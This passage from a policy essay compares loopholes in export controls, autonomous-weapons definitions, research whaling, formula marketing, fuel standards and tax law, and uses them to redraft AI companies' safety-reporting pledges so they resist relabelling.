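The same administration had made a more explicit promise about its own powers in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing powerful models with the government and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI. Ten days later, the government applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had first opened a Mythos-class model to the general public three days before the controls.

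People who call this licensing can point to how export controls usually work. Once the government controls an item, a company needs a licence to send it to the countries concerned. Most AI companies sell one online service to customers worldwide, so a control that reaches foreign customers affects the whole launch. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a company might need permission before some of its staff could work on its own model. A developer in that position has to ask the government before doing its ordinary business, whatever the government calls the procedure. Other developers may clear their next launch with officials to avoid the same treatment.

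The opposing argument is that "licensing" in this debate has meant a narrower rule that nobody may build or release a powerful model without approval. Export controls leave a company free to train a model and sell it at home. They rest on separate and much older powers, and in this case they applied to two models rather than to every developer. A disclaimer in an executive order also normally explains only what that order does. It doesn't give up powers the government holds under other laws.

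The expectation test gives a mixed result. Developers already knew that export controls could apply to AI models, because in January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A careful lawyer would therefore have treated export control and licensing as separate subjects. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping that rule, so a developer that read the June order after that had good reason to expect that it could launch without asking permission. The government probably kept to the wording of its promise, but for the two models concerned it came close to doing what the promise had ruled out. How close depends on whether the controls covered ordinary use by foreign customers and staff.

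A government that wants a say over a model without "licensing" it can use a different legal power and leave the disclaimer unchanged. Like Larkfield's labels, this is re-description, although officials may sincerely regard the two powers as different.

The September accord covers companies' duties but not when the government may restrict a model. The framework meant to support the June order was still not public three months later. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Without a public text, outsiders can't tell which models are in scope, what triggers a review or what a developer has agreed to, so they can't show that anyone is reading the framework too narrowly.

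Officials have a plausible reason to keep their exact tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass published tests and a hostile state could learn from them what worries officials. But that hardly justifies withholding who is covered or what happens to a model that does badly.

No public document told developers of open-weight models how the framework would treat them, even though government access before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards. Export law doesn't obviously fill this gap, because American regulations generally exclude technology that its owner has already made freely available to the public, and the 2025 rule explicitly exempted open weights. A developer could in theory escape controls on a closed model by giving the weights to everyone, which is the outcome the controls are meant to prevent.

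### Britain's definition of an autonomous system

A government can also make a promise easy to keep by defining what it forbids so narrowly that nothing qualifies. Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and then choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. It classed machines that followed pre-set rules as "automated" instead. The ministry said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

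The United States had used a much lower bar since 2012.

*UK, 2017: understands higher-level intent AND chooses its own course of action → autonomous*

*US, 2012: selects AND attacks targets without further human intervention → autonomous*

A drone that circles over an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored list of radar signals, and dives on the first match is autonomous under the American definition. It is not autonomous under the British one, which requires a machine to understand its commander's intent. Britain could therefore have built thousands of these drones and still truthfully denied having autonomous weapons. No machine in 2017 understood intent in the required sense, so the ministry's promise ruled out no weapon it could have built at the time.

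In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence objected to the UK government's definition of autonomous weapons in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and thought it limited Britain's part in international debates about these weapons. It asked for a definition closer to other countries' within eight months, but the government declined to change it at the time.

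The ministry had some reason for its position. Navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles for decades, and a definition that groups them with a machine that plans its own campaign isn't much use for deciding what to ban. But the ministry could have excluded defensive guns by name instead of setting a condition that also excluded almost every weapon people were worried about.

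The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". For the term "autonomous", British doctrine uses NATO's definition by default, which covers systems that decide and act towards their goals within set limits, using what they have learned about a changing situation, in ways that may be unpredictable. Neither the policy nor the definition requires a machine to understand anyone's intent, so whether they cover the circling drone is at least an open question.

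The dispute is now over the meaning of "context-appropriate". Under the 2022 policy, people can sometimes exercise control by setting a weapon's limits beforehand, without supervising each attack. An officer who chose the drone's search area and its list of radar signals might therefore have been involved enough, depending on how long the drone flies and who else is nearby. In December 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government again declined, partly because it feared that a narrow definition would soon be outdated.

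## Exemptions in whaling, infant formula and car fuel standards

AI pledges are too new to show what happens when people use an exemption for decades, but older rules on whaling, infant formula and car fuel economy give a better idea. The whaling rule is part of a treaty and the fuel standards are American law, so both are binding. The formula code only makes recommendations, so it is closer to an AI pledge.

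### Whaling for research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that belong to the 1946 whaling convention, voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. A government that objected in time was not bound by this moratorium. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, and the moratorium applied to it after the 1986–87 season.

The convention exempts scientific whaling. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) explains that a government may give its own nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention doesn't apply to whaling that meets the clause. People may also sell the meat. The exemption had a scientific use, since researchers can't examine the stomach contents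 of a live whale.

Japan began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, in its first season under the moratorium. *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, by WWF, a conservation group that campaigns on whaling, counts 840 whales that Japan killed under permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. Under the moratorium, it counts 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone, or about 415 a season. The figures come from the International Whaling Commission's catch records, which include whales that crews killed but lost.

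| Antarctic season | Whales Japan killed | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986–87 | 1,941 | Commercial, under Japan's objection |
| 1987–88 | 273 | First research permits |
| 2004–05 | 441 | Last season of JARPA |
| 2005–06 | 866 | First season of its successor, JARPA II |
| 2013–14 | 251 | Last season of JARPA II |
| 2014–15 | 0 | After the court's judgment |
| 2015–16 | 335 | First season of a third programme |

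The moratorium did substantially reduce Japan's catch. The first catch under permits was 86% smaller than the last commercial catch, and even the largest permit catch was less than half the last commercial one. But catches under permits gradually rose, and Japan set the only limit on them.

### How the court tested Japan's programme

Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in the "guise" of science. The court decided the case without ruling on that accusation. It split the exemption into two conditions:

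*permit is valid = programme involves scientific research AND the killing is for purposes of that research*

JARPA II met the first condition. It had research aims, such as monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species, and its scientists collected data systematically. Australia had proposed four criteria for scientific research, including peer review. The court thought these mostly described what one expert considered good science, but it declined to write its own definition.

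For the second condition, the court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court did not treat Japan's opinion as decisive and expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision. The judges examined why the programme involved killing whales, how many Japan planned to kill, how it chose that number and how many it actually killed. They also considered the programme's end date, published results and cooperation with other researchers.

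Most of the argument was about the number of whales to be killed. Under JARPA II, Japan planned to kill 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10%, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The minke figure was about twice that of JARPA in its last years. Japan's scientists had calculated how many minke whales they would need for each measurement. The table gives their figures for detecting a yearly fall in the pregnancy rate among mature females, starting from 90%.

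| Length of study | Fall of 1% a year | Fall of 1.5% a year | Fall of 2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 1,617 whales a year | 663 | 348 |
| 12 years | 213 | 87 | 45 |

The pattern follows from the statistics of trends. If researchers take *n* samples a year for *T* years and want to detect a yearly change of *b*, they need roughly

*n ∝ 1 / (b² × T³)*

Doubling the length of the study cuts the required yearly sample to about an eighth, and doubling the size of the change it is meant to detect cuts the sample to about a quarter. Someone who wanted to kill about 850 whales could therefore easily find defensible assumptions to justify that number.

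Australia said Japan had done this. Japan's research plan rarely explained why it used assumptions that needed more whales, and those choices kept leading to about 850 whales. The court didn't find that any one assumption was bad science. It accepted that six years could be a reasonable period for minke whales, but Japan gave inconsistent reasons for that period, and its own expert witness called it "arbitrary". Japan had used 12 years for fin whales and humpbacks, although it justified the large minke catch by the need to study all three species together.

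Other parts of the design didn't fit the aims either. By Japan's own calculations, one central measurement needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year, so its target of 50 of each was too low. Japan killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, yet it never revised the aims or the targets. It could not point to any study of whether nonlethal methods, such as taking small skin samples, could replace some of the killing. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of those whales.

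The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more for JARPA II.

In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had said the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The court noted the remark but held that officials may have other motives as long as the research aims alone justify the programme. It also held that Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but could not raise funds by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

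Two of the three bans that Australia relied on mention only "commercial" whaling, so a government could have argued that they didn't cover whaling that was neither scientific nor commercial. The court ruled this out by reading all three bans as covering any whaling that didn't qualify as research or as subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. Once Japan had failed to show that its whaling qualified for the research exemption, no one needed to prove that the whaling was commercial.

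The court found that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the commission's Scientific Committee for review, but still ruled against the programme. The ruling is a useful precedent for the view that publishing a document does not settle whether a company has kept a promise.

The court had reason to examine sample sizes, even though it claimed not to evaluate science. Japan itself accepted near the end of the hearings that its decision had to be "objectively reasonable". And if the court had accepted the label "research" without further review, each government could have decided how far the exemption reached. The objection that the judges were evaluating science still has some force, because it is hard to tell an unexplained assumption from a bad one.

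### What Japan did after the judgment

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then designed a new programme. The outline from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and called killing them "indispensable" for finding out their ages. An expert panel replied that Japan hadn't shown a need to kill whales in its proposal. Japan then did more analysis. *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015), from Japan's Fisheries Agency and Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the committee saw substantial progress on several of the panel's recommendations. The committee had no power to refuse a permit, and Japan resumed hunting in the 2015–16 season.

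In October 2015, shortly before the hunt, Japan withdrew disputes about marine life from the court's compulsory jurisdiction. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) describes this as an attempt to prevent another case like Australia's. Japan's stated reason referred to the UN treaty on the law of the sea, which has its own dispute procedures. Whatever its motive, Japan had lost under the court's test, and the withdrawal made it very hard for anyone to apply that test to the new programme.

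Three years later Japan gave up on the exemption and announced, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018), that it would leave the convention and resume commercial whaling in July 2019. The government argued that the commission was supposed to develop the whaling industry as well as conserve whales. A spokesman quoted in DW's *Japan withdraws from International Whaling Commission* (2018) said the hunt would stay in Japan's waters and out of the Antarctic.

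Japan killed fewer whales after it left the treaty, at least at first. In 2018, the last full year of permits, it killed 640 across the Antarctic and the North Pacific. In 2022, when it was openly whaling for commercial purposes, it killed 270. The industry is still trying to sell more whale meat, though. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reports that the operator of Japan's whaling ship took it to a new port in August to encourage people there to eat more of it.

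The court's test would also work quite well for AI pledges because it doesn't require proof of bad faith. A company that opened a "research preview" to two million people would have to explain what it hoped to learn and why fifty testers weren't enough. If it never analysed the data, or kept the preview open after answering its question, its claim to be doing research would look weak.

But the judges could examine Japan's published plan, which set out aims, methods and numbers, and the commission's count of the whales killed. AI companies, by contrast, often explain a preview in one sentence about feedback. Most AI pledges also have no court to rule on them, and a company can leave a pledge more easily than Japan left a treaty.

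### Milk for older babies

The World Health Organization's members adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in 1981, with only the United States voting against it. Companies had promoted formula heavily in poor countries, where many parents had to mix it with unsafe water. Mothers who stop breastfeeding have difficulty starting again, so even a short trial of formula can commit them to buying it. WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes and Subsequent Resolutions* (1981) describes the code as a set of recommendations and a minimum requirement. Article 5 bans advertising to the public for any product the code covers, according to the Finnish Food Authority's summary, *International Code of Marketing of Breast Milk Substitutes*.

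The code covers breast-milk substitutes, "including infant formula", and other milk products when companies market or represent them as a partial or total replacement for breast milk. It defines infant formula by the needs of babies up to between four and six months old, but it sets no upper age for breast-milk substitutes in general. Whether it covers a milk for older children therefore depends largely on how the seller presents the product.

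Manufacturers sold "follow-on" milks for babies from six months and "toddler" or "growing-up" milks for children from one year. They argued that these products accompany solid food and compete with cow's milk, not breast milk. The argument is reasonable for a two-year-old who no longer breastfeeds but weaker for a seven-month-old, and WHO recommends continuing breastfeeding to age two or beyond.

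Packaging was the more serious problem. A company could give its whole range the same brand name, logo and colours, and distinguish the products mainly by a number: 1 for newborns, 2 for follow-on milk, 3 for toddlers. An advertisement for number 3 also promoted number 1, which the company might not be allowed to advertise. Public health researchers call this cross-promotion.

There is decent evidence that parents don't notice the distinction between infant formula and toddler milk. Berry, Jones and Iverson surveyed parents in Australia, where manufacturers had agreed not to advertise infant formula but did advertise toddler milk. About two-thirds of the parents said they had seen advertisements for infant formula. Some of them were probably right, because the agreement didn't bind shops. But parents who had seen only the manufacturers' advertisements were more likely to say they had seen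 infant formula advertised than parents who had seen only the shops' advertisements.

American companies also spent about four times as much on advertising toddler milk in 2015 as in 2006, and the volume sold rose 2.6 times (Choi, Ludwig and Harris, 2020). Advertising and sales of infant formula fell over the same period. These figures don't establish that the code caused the shift, because the United States has no law implementing it, and companies had reason to enter the new market for toddler milk anyway. They do show how much a company can gain from selling a product in a neighbouring category.

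WHO took 35 years to settle which products count as breast-milk substitutes. Its 2016 guidance treats any milk marketed for children up to 36 months as one, and explicitly names follow-on and growing-up milks. It also says that companies shouldn't use their other baby foods to promote these milks indirectly, and that the foods' packaging should look different from the milks'. Member governments welcomed the guidance and asked countries to implement it, but it is still only a recommendation.

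In 2022, WHO, UNICEF and the campaign network IBFAN counted 144 of 194 countries with some legal measures based on the code, but judged only 32 of those to be substantially aligned with it. British and European Union rules, for example, tightly restrict advertising for infant formula but permit it for follow-on formula. They also require companies to make the two products easy to tell apart, which addresses the branding problem but leaves the age limit unchanged. Nestlé sets its own age limit, which is six months in some countries and twelve in others, compared with WHO's 36.

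For AI pledges, the lesson about branding is probably more useful than the one about the age limit. Suppose Larkfield publishes a thorough system card for Larkfield 4 and then sells "Larkfield 4 Fast", a different model with no system card. Customers may assume the tests covered both, much as parents assume an advertisement for toddler milk is about formula. A pledge could require the company to state, wherever it sells a model, which version it tested.

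The 2016 guidance also replaced a judgement about how a product was presented with an age range that anyone can read on the tin. This works because children's ages are easy to measure and roughly correspond to their need for breast milk. AI models have no equivalent measure, since neither their version numbers nor their training compute indicates danger as closely. The remedy also came far too slowly to be a model for AI, because many generations of AI models would be released during the 35 years it took to repair the definition.

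### Cars that count as trucks

After the oil crisis of 1973, Congress required carmakers to meet an average fuel economy across all the cars they sold each year. The standard for passenger cars reached 27.5 miles per gallon in 1985. Light trucks, which included pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles, had a separate and easier standard. It was 20.7 miles per gallon from 1996 to 2004. Lawmakers had in mind farmers and builders, who needed to carry heavy loads.

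Whether a vehicle counted as a truck depended on its features, not on who bought it or why. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small wagon launched in 2000, qualified because its owner could remove the seats to leave a flat floor for cargo. Subaru raised the ground clearance of its Outback for the 2005 model year, so that even the saloon version qualified.

The reward for this was larger than it looks, because of how the average works. The rule uses a harmonic mean, which adds up the fuel that the vehicles would burn over the same distance:

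*fleet average = total vehicles / sum of (vehicles of each model / its miles per gallon)*

Suppose a company sells 850,000 trucks that average 20 miles per gallon, which is below the truck standard. It then adds 150,000 small wagons that get 26. If the wagons count as trucks, the average rises to 1,000,000 / (850,000/20 + 150,000/26), or 20.7, and the company complies without improving any of its trucks. If the wagons instead count as cars, alongside 850,000 cars that average 27.6, they lower the car average to 27.3, just below the car standard. The company then has to improve its other vehicles, even though the wagons burn the same amount of fuel in both cases.

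Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half by the mid-2000s. The fuel standard was only one reason. Petrol was cheap for much of that time, many families liked sitting high up, and a federal tax on inefficient cars didn't apply to trucks. A 25% tariff on imported pickups also protected American manufacturers. It's hard to say how much of the growth would have happened under a single standard.

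Regulators responded by narrowing the definition of a truck. From the 2012 model year, a vehicle needed three rows of seats to qualify through its flat floor, which would have excluded the PT Cruiser. Regulators also moved more than a million two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles into the car category, though the four-wheel-drive version of the same vehicle could still count as a truck.

The larger change was to base each vehicle's target on its size. Regulators introduced this for light trucks in 2006, and Congress extended the approach to cars the next year. The measure is the footprint, the rectangle between the four wheels:

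*footprint = wheelbase × track width*

Smaller vehicles now get stricter targets, so adding a small wagon to a fleet of large trucks has lost most of its benefit. The change also addressed a concern that a flat standard pushed companies to sell smaller cars, which might protect their occupants less well in a crash.

But it gave companies a reason to build bigger vehicles. A car with a wheelbase of 105 inches and a track width of 62 inches has a footprint of 45.2 square feet. Stretching the wheelbase by four inches increases the footprint to 46.9 square feet. If the target falls by 0.7 miles per gallon for each extra square foot (an invented but plausible figure), the longer car's target is about 1.2 miles per gallon lower. Whether the stretch is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much more fuel the car burns because of the added weight.

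Whitefoot and Skerlos simulated these choices in 2012 and found that average vehicle size could rise by 2% to 32%, which would lower fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. The wide range shows how uncertain such models are. The clearest real-world evidence comes from Japan, where the target depended on weight and eased in steps. Ito and Sallee found that about a tenth of vehicles there had gained weight in response, by 110 kilograms on average, and that models clustered just above the steps. The American curve is smooth, so companies have no single point to aim for. The average footprint of new American vehicles rose by about 5% between 2008 and the early 2020s, mostly because buyers switched to larger types of vehicle.

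Trucks still have easier targets than cars of the same size, so the old incentive also remains, and by the early 2020s trucks made up more than 60% of new vehicles. Even so, the average fuel economy of new vehicles roughly doubled between 1975 and 2023, so a rule with a bad boundary can still do a lot of good. In 2025 Congress reduced the penalty for missing the standards to zero, though the standards remain law.

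The move to a measured attribute matters most for AI, because companies will redesign products around a number once a duty depends on it. Carmakers had a reason to enlarge a car's footprint because a larger one eased the duty. AI laws impose heavier duties on larger training runs, so developers have a reason to stay below the threshold, for instance by distilling a large model into a small one. Duties that changed gradually with size would weaken that incentive, as they do for American cars, though a safety-test requirement is harder to adjust in small steps than a fuel target.

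Averaging doesn't work for AI models as it does for cars. An efficient car offsets the fuel that a truck burns, but ten harmless models don't offset one that helps somebody build a weapon. Regulators also spent decades arguing about what counts as a truck, even though they can measure a vehicle's footprint with a tape measure and its fuel use in a laboratory. Tests of AI capabilities are much less settled, and a developer can often change the result by changing how it runs the model.

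## How to draft a commitment that survives relabelling

Anyone who drafts an AI pledge has to choose between precise rules and broad standards. American regulators took the first approach when they repaired their fuel standards with a more precise measurement, and the judges in the whaling case took the second when they asked whether Japan's choices were reasonable.

### Rules, standards and creative compliance

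A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the difference lies in when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court does most of it for a standard afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, but drivers and judges can apply it more cheaply. It becomes the cheaper choice once enough cases arise:

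*break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule / extra cost of applying the standard to one case*

Suppose a precise promise about AI releases costs $420,000 more to negotiate than a vague one but saves $28,000 in lawyers' and testers' time on each release. The savings cover the extra cost after 15 releases. The largest developers together could reach that number within months, so the precise promise looks cheaper unless changes in the technology mean they have to renegotiate the text before then.

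That calculation assumes that people who understand a rule will follow it in good faith. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to describe people who instead practise "creative compliance", keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. British employers, for example, owed national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so some financial firms paid part of their staff's salaries in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which is easy to sell but doesn't trade on such an exchange.

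Company accounting rules had a similar problem. In the 1980s, a British parent company had to include another company's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could take exactly half the shares, leave the other half to its bank, and let each side appoint three directors. If the parent's directors had two votes each, they could win every vote six to three. The other company still wasn't legally a subsidiary, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

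Broad standards have their own problems. In 1989, Parliament widened the definition to cover companies that the parent actually controlled. Advisers responded with joint ventures owned 50-50, in which each owner claimed that neither was in control. Regulators also took nine years and four drafts to adopt a principle that companies must report the substance of their deals. Companies demanded guidance on it, and some then treated the examples in the guidance as new rules to get round. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used the principle only once, against a small company. McBarnet suggests this was partly because losing a test case could reveal how weak the power was, while an untested power can still make people cautious.

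A pledge probably needs both specific rules and a standard behind them. The rules set out what engineers have to do for ordinary releases, and the standard covers releases that somebody has arranged to fall just outside the rules.

### Covering everything and listing the exceptions

Most AI pledges list what they cover, so anything new starts outside them. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the other way round. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that it treats every toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet, unless a country can justify having it:

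*chemical weapon = toxic chemical AND NOT (permitted purpose AND suitable type AND suitable quantity)*

The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Three conditions have to hold: the purpose must be permitted, and both the type and the quantity of the chemical must suit it. Catching escaped prisoners is a permitted purpose, but a government can't use nerve gas for it, because the type is unsuitable. A laboratory might justify a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not a tonne. The convention also lists chemicals to guide inspections, but the ban isn't limited to those chemicals. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith call the three-part test the "General Purpose Criterion" and argue that it applies to tear gas too.

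The same three questions apply to a preview of an AI model. A commitment could require that the preview be for testing, that its users be able to test the model, and that their number be limited to what testing requires. Larkfield's preview has a permitted purpose, but it goes to two million subscribers, far more than testing requires.

The drawback of this technique is that the argument moves to the exceptions. In 2002, Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, and more than 100 hostages died. Countries disagreed for years about whether the exception for law enforcement allowed such chemicals. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision by the convention's member states, declared their use as aerosols inconsistent with law enforcement. Law in Action's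 *Treating People Like Roaches* reports that 85 countries voted for the decision and 10 against, including Russia. According to the state news agency TASS, the Russian envoy objected that the decision didn't name the chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. But the decision explicitly leaves other permitted purposes unaffected, so farmers and doctors have little to fear from it. Still, without a list, a country can't check in advance whether a particular substance is allowed.

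### Clauses against circumvention

Tax authorities spent decades closing one scheme at a time while advisers designed the next. Many countries have therefore added a general clause that cancels the benefit of an artificial arrangement even if it satisfies every specific rule. Britain's version, in the *Finance Act 2013* (2013), has two parts:

*arrangement is abusive = a tax advantage is one of its main purposes AND nobody could reasonably regard it as reasonable*

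Courts consider whether the result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the arrangement involves contrived steps, and whether it is meant to exploit a gap in the law. The British tax authority's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (HMRC, 2020) describes the second condition as a "double reasonableness" test. A judge who thinks an arrangement is unreasonable must still allow it if other people could reasonably disagree. Ordinary choices, such as saving through a tax-free account or trading through a company, are safe. HMRC must prove abuse, and it must ask an independent panel whether the arrangement was reasonable before applying the clause. The panel's opinion doesn't bind HMRC, but a court must consider it.

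The American equivalent is the economic substance doctrine, which judges developed and Congress wrote into law in 2010. Under the wording that Preng, Webber and Vasquez quote in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, a transaction has substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

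A recent case shows both the strength of the doctrine and the uncertainty it creates. The telecommunications group Liberty Global exploited a gap between the starting dates of two provisions in the 2017 tax law. In April 2026 an appeal court refused it a $2.4 billion deduction and upheld a 40% penalty, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. The court held that following the provisions mechanically was no defence if the company was seeking a benefit that Congress had not intended. Judge Eid, who dissented, has since written that the majority's approach leaves too much to the courts and the government for taxpayers to know how the law applies to them. American courts still disagree about when to use the doctrine, sixteen years after Congress wrote it into law. Five months before the Liberty Global ruling, the Tax Court had required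 judges to decide separately whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply it, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*.

Under the American test, a preview of an AI model would have substance if the label came with some real change, such as fewer users, and the company had a reason for it other than avoiding a report. But a company could get around that test fairly easily by adding a small restriction, such as a daily message limit. The British test is harder to satisfy with such a minor change, and its safeguards are fairer to the company.

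### Functions, dates and reasons

The 1989 change to company accounts replaced a test of form (who owns which shares) with a test of function (who actually runs the company). A pledge can also use a test of function, based on who can use a model and what it can do for them. California's definition of "deploy" already works this way for outsiders. Its weak point is the "primary purpose" of the access, the only part that depends on the company's own account.

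Choosing a single event as the trigger invites a company to avoid or postpone that event. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, so countries could still make and store them. The later convention bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using them. A pledge can similarly list several events and make the duty fall due at the earliest:

*due date = min(first outside user, first unsupervised action outside a test environment, 30 days after staff start to rely on the model)*

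Tying the report to several events is particularly useful for internal models because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a company may gradually move from experimenting with a system to depending on it without any moment that looks like deployment. The drawback is that an early report may describe a model that changes considerably before most people see it.

The whaling judges also looked at whether Japan's programme had an end date. A preview should have one too, since a company that is running it to learn something can say when it expects to know. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, and one that is too short will cut off useful trials. If the limit starts again with each new version, a company can run previews back to back indefinitely.

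A company can publish its reasons for using an exemption with little effort, and requiring it to do so forces it to commit to an explanation early. The convention requires a country to give reasons if it can't supply full details of another state's weapons on its territory. American tax law adds a financial incentive to disclose. Wood LLP's *The Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* puts the penalty for a transaction without substance at 20%, rising to 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. In the 2025 case, the Tax Court held that the taxpayer must disclose them with the tax return and that later disclosure doesn't reduce the penalty. An early explanation would also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

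An outside interpreter could also have settled it. Britain's tax panel is a reasonable model because it gives opinions and leaves judgments to the courts. A company could ignore an opinion, but only in public. The interpreter needs confidential information, experts and enough money to work quickly, and it may become as timid as the accounting panel.

Finally, a company can promise to give notice before it weakens a commitment. A country that wants to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention must give 90 days' notice and explain why. California, by contrast, gives developers up to 30 days *after* a material change to publish it. Notice periods also delay correcting honest mistakes, so they should apply only to changes that loosen a duty, and someone has to judge which changes those are.

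### Redrafting the promise to publish reports

In 2023, companies promised the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Almost every word after "all" gives a company a way to avoid reporting. For example, it could say that an upgrade isn't new or that a preview isn't a release. The reports should also include the safety evaluations "conducted", so a company can leave these out by not conducting any.

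A version that uses the techniques above might read as follows.

1. We will publish a safety report on every general-purpose AI system that we or our affiliates develop. A system means a model together with the settings, tools and computing power that people use it with. Names, labels and version numbers make no difference.
2. The report is due on the earliest of three dates: when anyone outside our group can use the system; when it can act outside a closed test environment without a person approving each action; and 30 days after our staff first rely on its work.
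3. The report will cover dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, important limitations and effects on society. If we have not tested for something on this list, we will say so. If publishing a result would be dangerous, we will say that we have withheld it and give it to the panel.
4. *Small systems.* We owe no report if training the system, and every model whose answers it learned from, took fewer than 10²⁴ operations in total.
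5. *Testing.* Up to 1,000 outsiders whom we have chosen as testers may use a system before we report on it, for up to 60 days. Time spent testing earlier versions counts towards the 60 days.
6. *Similar systems.* A two-page report is enough if we can show that the system is less than 5 percentage points better at every dangerous task than one system on which we have published a full report, and that its safeguards are at least as strong as that system's.
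7. *Internal systems.* While only our staff use a system, we may give the full report to the panel and publish a summary.
8. We may use an exception only if we first publish which one we are using and why it applies.
9. If one of the main purposes of an arrangement is to avoid or delay a report, and nobody could reasonably think it consistent with telling people about risks before they face them, we owe the report as if we had not made the arrangement.
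10. An independent panel, whose members we cannot choose or dismiss alone, will decide disputes about this text within 14 days and publish its reasons.
11. We will announce any weakening of this promise 90 days before it takes effect. The old text will continue to apply to systems already in training on the day of the announcement.

This version is much longer than the original, and a company would need a lawyer to follow parts of it. The table applies both versions to three real releases and an invented one. For OpenAI and Google, the original includes the scope clause they signed in July 2023.

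| System | Old promise | New promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Applies only if the "current" frontier means that of 2023 | Report due on 14 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Probably applies, but the label invites a dispute and there is no due date | Full report due on 25 March 2025 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 update | Doubtful, because Google said it ran on an existing model | Report due on 12 February 2026 |
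| A model that only Larkfield's staff use | Never applies | Full report to the panel and a public summary, within 30 days of staff relying on it |

The draft would have made it difficult for OpenAI to publish only two pages on GPT-4.1, because it requires a comparison with a single earlier system. GPT-4.1 was probably no better than o1 at most dangerous tasks, but its safeguards may have been closer to GPT-4o's weaker ones. If a company could choose a different system for each comparison, it might release a model with o1's skills and GPT-4o's safeguards, which would be riskier than either. The requirement is sound, but companies would sometimes have to write a full report when a short one would be enough.

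Google couldn't have used the testing exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because anyone could use the model from the first day. It also wouldn't have mattered which model Deep Think ran on, because the draft counts a new reasoning mode as part of the system. Google says it had already run tests on both, so neither deadline would have required it to delay either launch for testing.

### What still gets through

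Larkfield's lawyers would look for a loophole in the word "rely" first. If engineers use a new model to write code and check every line, the company can say that it is evaluating the model and doesn't yet rely on it. The panel could reject that argument once the code is running in a product, but Larkfield might gain several months before then. The panel would also have to know about the model to object, and no drafting technique can reveal a system that a company keeps secret.

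The lawyers could also exploit weak tests. Suppose Larkfield's last reported model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and its new one can really complete 40%. With 100 tasks for each model, the standard error of the difference is

*√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.067*

or 6.7 percentage points. The measured rise would have to exceed about 13 points to count as statistically significant, which would happen only about a third of the time. Larkfield could therefore usually report "no significant increase" and publish two pages.

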